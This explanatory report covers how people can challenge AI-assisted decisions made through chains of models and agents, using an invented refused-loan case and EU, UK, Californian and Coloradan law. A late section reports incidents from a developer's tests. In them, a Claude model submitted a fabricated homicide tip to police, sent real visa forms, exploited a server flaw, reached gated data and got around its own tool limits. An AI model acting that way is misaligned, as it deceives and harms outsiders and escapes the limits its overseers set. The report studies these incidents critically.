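# Challenging AI Decisions and Organising Human Oversight of Linked Models and Tools

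## What counts as an AI decision, and who takes part in it?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a job interview or a benefit. Sometimes software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. This is usually called an automated decision, although legal definitions vary. In other cases, software does most of the assessment, and a person then reads its recommendation or signs a letter. In the broad sense, an AI decision is any decision about a person that a model's output helped to shape, so the term covers both cases.

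That output often comes from several pieces of software linked in sequence and supplied by different organisations. Anyone who wants to dispute the outcome then has to find someone who knows what went wrong and someone with the power to fix it, and these may be different people. The organisation using the software also has to decide where in the sequence to put its staff.

### Models, tools, agents and chains

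A model is a program that uses patterns found in data to turn inputs into outputs. In a simple case, statisticians fit a credit model to records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and the model then estimates a new applicant's chance of repayment from facts about them. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is built in a similar way from enormous quantities of text, and can read a payslip or write a letter.

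Much automation involves no model. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan distinguish software that applies rules people wrote by hand, software that copies the past judgements of human assessors, and software that learns its rules from data about outcomes. A single loan application can involve more than one kind, such as a minimum income rule that managers wrote into a policy document and a learned forecast of repayment. The difference matters when somebody asks for reasons, because a manager can defend or change the written rule, but there may be nobody who wrote the learned pattern.

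A tool is software that a model can call on to fetch information or to act, such as a database search or an email account. An agent is a language model that has tools and chooses its own steps. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the defining feature of an agent is that the language model determines, while the task is running, which actions to take, in what order and how many. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore take different paths, whereas traditional software typically follows a route that a programmer set in advance. Some paths have a handful of steps and some have thousands, and whatever the agent retrieves early on becomes part of the input to its later steps.

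In January 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gave the example of an AI agent in insurance that could enter data, go through unstructured claim records, flag possible fraud and recommend what to do. The regulator also found companies using the word "agent" for chatbots with no external tools, which this report does not count as agents.

A chain consists of two or more components (models, data sources or tools) joined so that the output of one feeds the next. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the everyday example of a home thermostat that runs on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own.

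### A refused loan

In an invented example, Ana Ruiz applies on a lender's website to borrow 12,000 euros and uploads her payslips and bank statements. Her application then goes through the following steps.

| Step | What it passes on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Monthly income, taken from the uploaded papers | A software company, as an online service |
| Credit score | A number estimating how likely Ana is to repay | A credit bureau, which collects records of people's borrowing |
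| Risk model | Ana's rank among applicants, based on income, score and loan size | The lender's own analysts |
| Agent | A summary of the file and a draft refusal | A second software company, using a language model from an AI laboratory |
| Loan officer | A signed refusal | The lender, as the officer's employer |

Ana has two part-time jobs that together pay 3,400 euros a month. The document reader picks up the payslip from only one of them and records her monthly income as 2,100 euros. Every later step uses that figure, and the refusal letter gives low income as the reason. The letter carries the lender's name, but four other organisations took part in the decision, and Ana has not knowingly dealt with any of them.

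The agent has two suppliers because companies commonly build agents this way. Most of the thirty agents surveyed in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on a model from one of the leading AI companies, with further layers of software on top.

Researchers have built a chain similar to this one for insurance. The experimental system in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) extracts the relevant facts from an application, calculates any quantities it needs, looks up the right rule in a synthetic guidebook and applies it. It then accepts the application, rejects it or refers it to a human underwriter. The system is meant to handle clear passes and clear failures itself, so that people see only the doubtful files. At Ana's lender, by contrast, an officer signs every refusal. Whether this protects applicants better than the insurance design depends on what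 the officer does before signing.

### How a score becomes a decision

A credit agency scores an applicant by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics, looking at how those people behaved, and predicting that the applicant will do the same. The score leads to a refusal only if somebody attaches that consequence to it, usually by choosing a threshold.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The company sends payments to a human reviewer only if they score at least 0.75, so this one goes through, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it wrongly, or the score may have been reasonable and the threshold wrong for that kind of payment. A person would have reviewed the payment if the company had set the threshold at 0.70. In Ana's case,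 suppose the lender's managers decided, months before she applied, to turn down everyone in the bottom fifth of the risk model's ranking. The agent finds that she is in that group and drafts the rejection letter, and the managers have never heard of her.

So it is not obvious which act in the chain is the decision. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, considered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

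The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Based on this finding, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision about the person if the score plays a determining role in whether credit is granted. One refusal can therefore involve two decisions, one by the organisation that produces the score and one by the bank. Ana's case is less clear than OQ's because the lender's risk model combines the bureau's score with her income and the size of the loan, so someone would have to establish how much the score counted.

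Legislators have also addressed AI outputs other than final decisions. The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* lists predictions, recommendations and decisions among the outputs. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, covers scores, rankings and other output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual, though whether a duty applies depends on further legal thresholds.

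### The parties

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds or supplies a system or one of its components. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Ana's lender is the deployer, and it is also a developer because its analysts built the risk model. The document-reading company, the credit bureau, the agent's vendor and the AI laboratory are developers in the ordinary sense, though a statute may exclude one of them. Colorado's act, for instance, covers companies that design or market a component for use in such decisions, but not a company whose component someone else builds into a system without the company's actual knowledge.

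People often call the deployer "the operator". The EU AI Act also uses that word for providers, importers and distributors, so "deployer" is less ambiguous.

An affected person is anyone whose interests the decision touches, whether or not they dealt with the system. Ana is an affected person, and if she wanted the money for her daughter's course fees, so is her daughter, who never filled in a form. A reviewer is a person who reconsiders a single decision and has the power to change it, such as a member of the lender's complaints team. The loan officer has a similar power before the letter goes out.

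Auditors, who may work for the lender or come from outside, examine how the system behaves over many cases. Regulators are the public bodies that enforce the law, and several can oversee the same loan: a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and, under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority. OQ complained to a regulator, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ then took the commissioner to court.

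### Oversight, challenge and audit

Human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people monitor, stop, correct or override a system while it runs. Much of it consists of settings. The ICO's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* describes agents that must ask permission to spend above a fixed amount, and agents that a person can watch live as they browse the web. Ana's lender allows its agent to read files and draft letters but not to send them. Oversight also includes the officer's signature, and a team leader switching the agent off after noticing that refusals have doubled in a day.

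Challenging a decision means disputing that particular decision and asking for it to be changed. For example, Ana writes to the lender that she earns 3,400 euros, not 2,100. A reviewer opens her payslips, finds two, and runs the application again. Ana may get her loan, but the document reader will keep missing second payslips in other people's files unless the reviewer reports the error to someone who can fix it.

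An audit examines many cases in a structured way. Suppose that auditors draw 2,000 of last year's applications, compare the recorded incomes with the payslips, and find that the reader missed a payslip in forty of them. They can report that the reader gets 98 per cent of incomes right, that its errors fall on people with two jobs, and that the lender should have it corrected. Ana is one of the forty, but the audit does not reopen her file, and the reader's overall accuracy does not address the error in her case.

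Organisations confuse these activities in ways that harm applicants. A lender may reply to a complaint by pointing out that an officer signed the letter, even though the officer signed it before Ana mentioned her second job. Or it may reply that the system passed its audit, but any individual refusal could still be wrong.

All of these activities rely on a trace, a time-ordered record of what each component received, did and passed on. Solozobov recommends that it include the data available at the time, the version of the model, the thresholds that applied and the outcome. Without the data available at the time, a reviewer could see that Ana's recorded income was 2,100 euros but not find out where the figure came from.

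### What a chain changes

When a single organisation uses a single model, the people who answer a complaint can in principle access the data, the model and the result. They may lose that access when models and tools are linked in a chain. This concern rests mostly on arguments about how chains are built, and cases and experiments are needed to show how often the problem occurs and how much harm it does.

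Perhaps no party sees everything that goes into an AI decision. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but not much further. Ana's lender has the bureau's score without the reasoning behind it, and the CJEU considered lenders to be generally in this position. The AI laboratory may not know that its language model writes loan refusals. Knowing the other parties also doesn't give an organisation control over them. According to the AI Agent Index, individual developers often control only some of the inputs and processes. How to divide responsibility among the parties is a separate dispute.

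Components also change as suppliers update their models, and Cobbe and colleagues expect that customers will often lack the visibility or capacity to reassess them. If the document-reading company releases a version that records income after tax instead of before it, the lender's risk model will treat every later applicant as poorer, even though the lender has changed nothing. Colorado's act requires developers to notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. Such notice would not help when an agent takes a different path from one day to the next without any update.

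An early mistake can also become harder to spot as it passes from one component to the next. The document reader may have been unsure about Ana's papers, but it passes on only a number in a field marked "monthly income", and the risk model cannot distinguish a missed payslip from a low wage. The agent then uses the number to write that the applicant's income is too low for the sum requested. To the officer reading that sentence, a guess about a scanned page looks like a fact about Ana. The ICO warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which plausible but false information from one agent spreads through the stages of a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that an applicant could tell a loan officer about an error in her credit file, but an automated process may not give her that chance.

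A chain could also catch an error. Ana's bank statements show two employers paying her every month. A component that compared those deposits with the recorded income would have caught the error before the risk model ran, as would an officer who opened the statements.

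## Who has a legal right to challenge a decision?

The best-known legal rights to challenge an AI decision depend on how much of the decision the software made. Before Ana could use one of them to make the lender look at her second payslip, she would have to show that the software played a large enough part in her refusal. In the EU and Britain, the right doesn't apply if a person made a real contribution to the decision. California's new rules are close to that. In Colorado, the right can apply even if an officer signed the decision, as long as the software's output carried enough weight.

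Ana also has rights that do not depend on automation, such as the right to make the lender correct wrong data about her. These rights get less attention than those that cover automated decisions, but they may be more useful to an applicant when a person signed the refusal letter.

### Decisions made solely by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal is serious enough, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. For most applicants, the difficult condition to meet is that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

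The CJEU reads the article as a ban with exceptions, so a company that makes such a decision when no exception applies breaks the law even if nobody complains. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

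A company might try to avoid these rules by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

For Ana, the answer depends on what the officer did before signing, which she cannot tell from her letter. An officer who signs forty refusals an hour from the agent's summaries has probably contributed nothing meaningful, so the refusal counts as solely automated and Article 22 helps her. If the officer opened her file, had the power to lend and still missed the second payslip, the officer probably did contribute, and Article 22 then does not help her, even though the income figure is just as wrong. She could also argue that the bureau's score was itself the automated decision, as in the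 SCHUFA ruling, if it played a determining role in the refusal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list the conditions under which a company may automate a decision, and a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead. The article would still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 came from a companion proposal and did not change Article 22. The existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

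Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its rules on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For most other decisions, a company no longer needs one of the EU's three exceptions, but Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

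British applicants are therefore no longer protected by a general ban, but they now have a right to contest that covers solely automated decisions more evenly. Ana still faces much the same threshold as in the EU, because this right does not cover her if the officer's involvement was meaningful.

In Brazil and China, some rights to challenge a decision depend on whether it was made solely by automated means. Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of such decisions, expressly including those that define a person's credit profile. The law does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review, because a presidential veto in 2019 removed that requirement. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests. It also lets them refuse a decision made solely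 by automated means.

### California: software that substantially replaces a person

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027. The test is whether a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement, so the test is closer to "solely" than its wording suggests. The regulations define human involvement as requiring a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other information relevant to the case, and have the power to change the decision as a result.

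The California test is close to Europe's in practice, with the advantage that its conditions are written in the rules. An officer who reads only the agent's summary would seem to fail the second condition, because Ana's bank statements are relevant and the officer never looked at them. If the test is met, the business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Exceptions include one for some tools that assess ability in hiring and admissions.

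Many Californians will not be able to use these rules to challenge a decision. The regulations apply to a business only if its annual revenue exceeds roughly 28 million dollars, if it processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They exclude insurance and public benefits. Lending is covered, but the privacy statute behind the regulations exempts personal information that financial firms handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption could cover most of the loan file of a Californian in Ana's position.

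### Colorado: output that materially influences the result

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The legislature replaced it before it took effect. The House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the bill's official history (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

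The new act, SB 26-189, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing and public benefits. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Having a human decision-maker does not by itself determine whether either condition is met. The act has no size threshold, so it covers small lenders as well as large ones, and it also covers non-profits.

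Under Colorado's statute, someone who receives an adverse outcome can ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind it, and can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The person can correct facts, such as Ana's income, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The deployer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. A lender that turns down fifty thousand small loans a year might argue that reopening each file would cost more than the loans would earn. The rest of the review provision is generous to applicants, so its value to them depends a good deal on how far regulators accept that argument.

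The act also creates no private right to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. If Ana's lender ignored her request, she could complain but could not sue it under the act.

Some industries are largely outside the law's scope. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers. Fraud prevention is also excluded, so an applicant refused a loan because of a fraud flag might have fewer rights than one refused because of a low score.

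### The refused loan, step by step

The table applies the tests to each step in Ana's chain, on the assumption that her lender falls within each law.

| Step | EU and Britain | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Supplies data and makes no decision by itself | Supplies data and does not itself replace a decision-maker | Arguably covered, since its figure feeds the risk model as well as the officer |
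| Credit score | In the EU, may itself be a decision if it plays a determining role | Covered if the lender decides without human involvement | Covered if it was more than trivial and affected the result |
| Risk model | Covered if the officer's part was not meaningful | Same as for the credit score | Very likely covered, because the ranking put Ana in the group that managers had chosen to refuse |
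| Agent | Same as for the risk model | Same as for the credit score | A plain summary or draft is outside; a recommended refusal is probably inside |
| Loan officer | Ends the right by contributing meaningfully | Ends the right by meeting all three conditions | Ends the right only if the output was a trivial factor or did not affect the result |

The mistake happened in the document reader, the component that fits these laws worst. Colorado excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". Ana's reader probably isn't excluded, because it passes its figure to another model. But if the lender dropped the score and the risk model and had the officer decide from the agent's one-page summary, the reader and the agent would look much more like excluded tools, even though the summary would still give Ana's income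 as 2,100 euros.

The exclusion makes sense for software that tidies up a file. It is harder to defend for software that selects which facts the officer will see, since leaving out a payslip can determine the outcome of an application, just as a low score can. A regulator could argue that the word "solely" resolves this problem, because a summary that changes the result does more than summarise. The statute could be read that way, but Ana would first have to find out that the summary was incomplete.

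### How wide should Colorado's test be?

The attorney general may clarify "materially influence" by rule, and how to define the term became one of the main disputes in the rulemaking. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, contained two versions of the definition.

Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its impact on the outcome was trifling or incidental. Any larger impact counts, even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it was not "substantial", and it may be trivial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

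Both versions presume that an output, such as a score or recommendation, materially influences a decision if the output is about the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or uses it to screen the file, and it is consistent with the outcome. Ana's refusal meets all three conditions. The lender could rebut the presumption, but the evidence it would need differs between the versions.

One officer, for example, reads the payslips, writes down a decision and only then looks at the risk ranking. Another looks at the ranking first, spends ten minutes on the bank statements and agrees with the ranking. Under Standard 1, the first officer's note gives the lender good evidence of independent judgement. The second officer would need other persuasive proof of it, which is hard to produce after seeing the answer. Under Standard 2, either officer's review might be enough if they considered substantial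 other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject and had authority to decide. Standard 2 is therefore easier for a deployer to escape, and it relies on the assumption that people can set aside a score they have just read.

Business groups want a narrower test than the statute alone provides. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told the department that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked it to tighten the test. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, favoured a strengthened form of Standard 2. It also wanted the rules to recognise that software which only picks out cases for human review does not materially influence a decision.

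The department issued an interim draft on 6 October that adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed Standard 2 on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce but criticised the presumption. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so the Chamber argues that it confuses correlation with causation and reduces the incentive to have people review decisions.

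There is a good case for keeping the presumption and letting careful lenders rebut it. Lenders need that chance because agreement proves little, since a competent officer and an accurate model should agree most of the time. But the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the lender has the officer's notes, the log of what the officer opened and the training records. Ana has only a letter, and someone in her position could rarely prove that the model influenced the officer.

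Crenshaw also asked the department to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs. That seems reasonable for a rule like "no loans to applicants earning under 1,500 euros a month", as long as the income figure is right. But Ana's lender also applies a fixed rule set by people when it refuses everyone in the bottom fifth of the risk model's ranking. If the exemption included cut-offs applied to a model's output, many scoring systems could fall outside the act just because a manager had chosen the cut-off.

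Consumer groups think the drafts are already too lenient. In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for rules that would close loopholes in the statute. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. She was criticising the draft rules generally, but her criticism fits Standard 2 rather well, because a lender can now prepare its defence in advance by giving each officer some other documents to review and recording that they did so.

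### Will anyone enforce the Colorado act in January?

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and the review right by 1 January 2027. No final rules had been reported by early December 2026, so the interim draft could still change.

A lawsuit may matter more to applicants in the short term. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), they argued that the law violated developers' free speech rights by forcing them to build state-approved views on diversity into their products. The replacement act omits the duty of care they objected to, so xAI may have to change its case.

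The pause agreed in that lawsuit nevertheless carries over to the replacement law, SB 26-189. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action over alleged violations of the 2024 law or of any replacement passed in the same legislative session. This applies to alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to make that request, and there were no reports by early December that it had. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also describes the pause as covering SB 26-189.

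If the department adopted its rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file, and the court would then need time to rule. If a Colorado lender refused someone like Ana on 10 January and ignored her request for a review, the attorney general could not pursue that violation later under the current order, even if xAI lost. Since nobody else can enforce the review duty, her right would be unenforceable for the first weeks or months after the act took effect.

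### Rights that depend on the type of decision

Some newer EU laws grant rights over a particular kind of decision, even when software plays a smaller part in it. The most useful one for Ana is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Ana's 12,000 euro loan is well below the directive's general limit of 100,000 euros. The document reader, the credit score and the risk model all process her data automatically, so she should have these rights even though an officer signed the decision.

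The Platform Work Directive gives similar rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Suppose one of Ana's two jobs is delivering meals. She can ask for an explanation and a review of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. A human must make any decision to suspend or close her account.

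Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, Ana would therefore have to rely on existing national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems somewhat as product safety law regulates machines, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, but it gives no general right to have a decision reconsidered.

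The main high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

### What is left when a person has signed

The GDPR's rights to see personal data and correct errors in it apply however the lender reached its decision. Ana can ask for the income figure the lender recorded, point to the second payslip and demand that the lender correct the error. But these rights cover only the data, so the lender could change 2,100 to 3,400 and still refuse the loan, even though its own file would then contradict its reason for refusing. She could also apply again.

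Discrimination law also applies whether or not a decision was automated. In EU law, an apparently neutral practice can be indirect discrimination if it puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The document reader's errors affect people with two jobs. If considerably more women than men combine part-time jobs, Ana could argue that relying on the reader disadvantages women, regardless of who signed the letters or what the lender intended. She would need figures on other applicants, which her own file does not contain. In Colorado, SB 26-189 leaves existing discrimination claims intact, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with the act or that software was involved.

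Consumer protection law is more uneven, and is most useful when the company has misled people about its process. If the lender's website promised that an experienced underwriter reads every application, but officers signed whatever the agent drafted, Ana could complain about the promise without having to prove that the refusal was automated. Colorado's legislators also preserved existing consumer remedies, but only the attorney general can enforce the new review duty.

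People can also challenge a public body's decision through judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. One argument for applying it to AI-assisted decisions in Britain starts from a case about schools. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected leaders had dropped, and the House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Lawyers now call this the Tameside duty.

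Suppose a council uses the same document reader to assess requests for hardship payments, and the reader counts one claimant's payslip twice. An official sees the inflated income and refuses the request. If the official was meaningfully involved, the claimant cannot use the right to contest a solely automated decision. But the official needed to know the claimant's income and, on this argument, failed to make reasonable inquiries by relying on the tool's figure without opening the payslips or at least knowing how often the tool gets them wrong. The official's involvement helps the claimant here, because the duty to inquire falls on the person who decides.

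The duty is not demanding, however. British courts generally let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A council that had tested the reader and found it right 98 per cent of the time would have a credible defence. The claimant's case is much stronger if she had already pointed out the mistake, or if another document in the file plainly contradicted the figure.

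A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling in England gives the argument some support from a neighbouring area of law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. Public bodies in Britain have a statutory duty to consider equality. The court found that the force had breached this duty because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court accepted that this was understandable, but held that it did not discharge the force's own duty. A council that used its supplier's secrecy to excuse a lack of inquiry could expect a similar response, although the equality duty is more specific than the Tameside one.

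Judicial review has practical limits too. In England and Wales a claimant must act promptly and normally within three months, and usually needs a lawyer. If she wins, the court will generally cancel the decision and send it back to the council, which may refuse again after looking at the payslips properly. Ana cannot use judicial review against her lender, because the lender is a private company.

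## What can people do about an agent they never dealt with?

Ana at least knows which company refused her loan. Suppose a debt collector uses an agent to trace a man who owes money on a van. The agent mistakes Ana for his wife and emails her employer to ask about her wages, and the payroll office puts a note on her file. Ana was never the debt collector's customer, and it is doubtful whether anyone has made a decision about her. Her GDPR rights to see and correct her data don't depend on being a customer, but to use them she would first have to learn that the email exists and who sent it.

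An agent can also affect strangers in other ways, such as by filing a report about them or changing a record they share with its user. One of the best-documented cases so far happened during a company's own tests.

### The Philadelphia tip

The Philadelphia Police Department has a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where people can submit tips about unsolved homicides. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in and submitted a tip form for a real case. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

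In a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, a Claude model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It added a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact details blank. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

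Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

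The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice it and another nine to tell them. The department called the delay "unacceptable". It said unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its own tools. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly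 less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It attributed most of the behaviour to persistence, its term for a model working around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

"Minimal" seems a fair description of the harm in Philadelphia, but the harm was small because the tip ended up in spam, not because of Anthropic's precautions. A detective who read it might have spent a day looking for a witness who did not exist.

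Anthropic's models also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications. It learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October, so here too the recipient depended on the company to disclose what had happened.

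### Do published agent systems offer a way to object?

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for such a route in 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents with enough detail to examine, so the sample is not representative. A single coder recorded whether particular functions were clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent in each document.

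The rules for the last two functions, recovery and contestability, were fairly strict. Recovery required a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect outside the system. Contestability required a way for people to challenge an action and get a review or a remedy, so it did not count as clearly present if there was only a feedback form with no documented review.

| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
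|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

In the three rows that add up to 62, the coder judged that the function did not apply to one document. The only clear case of contestability came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of a working agent. The documents often noted that agents affect outsiders, and 30 made such effects clear, but they rarely said how an outsider would hear about an action or object to it.

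Many of the documents describe agents that retry a failed task. Shi and DiFranzo did not count this as recovery, because retrying helps the agent finish its task but does not address any effect it has already had on someone else. If the debt collector's agent writes to the wrong employer and then corrects this by writing to the right one, it completes its task, but the note stays on Ana's file.

These counts are weak evidence about products in use. Almost three quarters of the sample are research papers, and a paper on how well an agent books flights has no particular reason to describe a complaints department. The other 17 documents did no better, with one clear case of contestability and none of recovery, but several are frameworks or commentaries rather than product descriptions. No second coder checked the judgements. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what the public can see, since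 companies may have controls they don't publish. That limit matters less for someone in Ana's position, who can't easily use a complaints route that nobody has told her about.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier, like the tracking number on a parcel. The agent's software would create the number when it sent the email and store it with the record of who had authorised the task. Ana's employer could give her the number, and she could quote it to the debt collector without seeing the agent's instructions or its full log.

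The number only helps if it leads to a responsible organisation, so the email would also have to name the debt collector. Part of the technology for this exists. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. The EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. However, people can know that a message came from an AI system without knowing whose system it was, and a person like Ana never sees a signature that a web server checks.

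Identifiers carry a privacy risk when an agent works for a private individual. If the agent showed the same number everywhere, websites could combine its visits into a profile of that person. Using a new number for each action would largely prevent this, as long as only the company behind the agent could link the numbers to the person. Identifiers would do little against fraudsters, who would leave them out or forge them.

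The Philadelphia police form had no field for such a number. The police would have needed software to read it from the web request and save it with the tip, and someone would still have had to check the spam folder.

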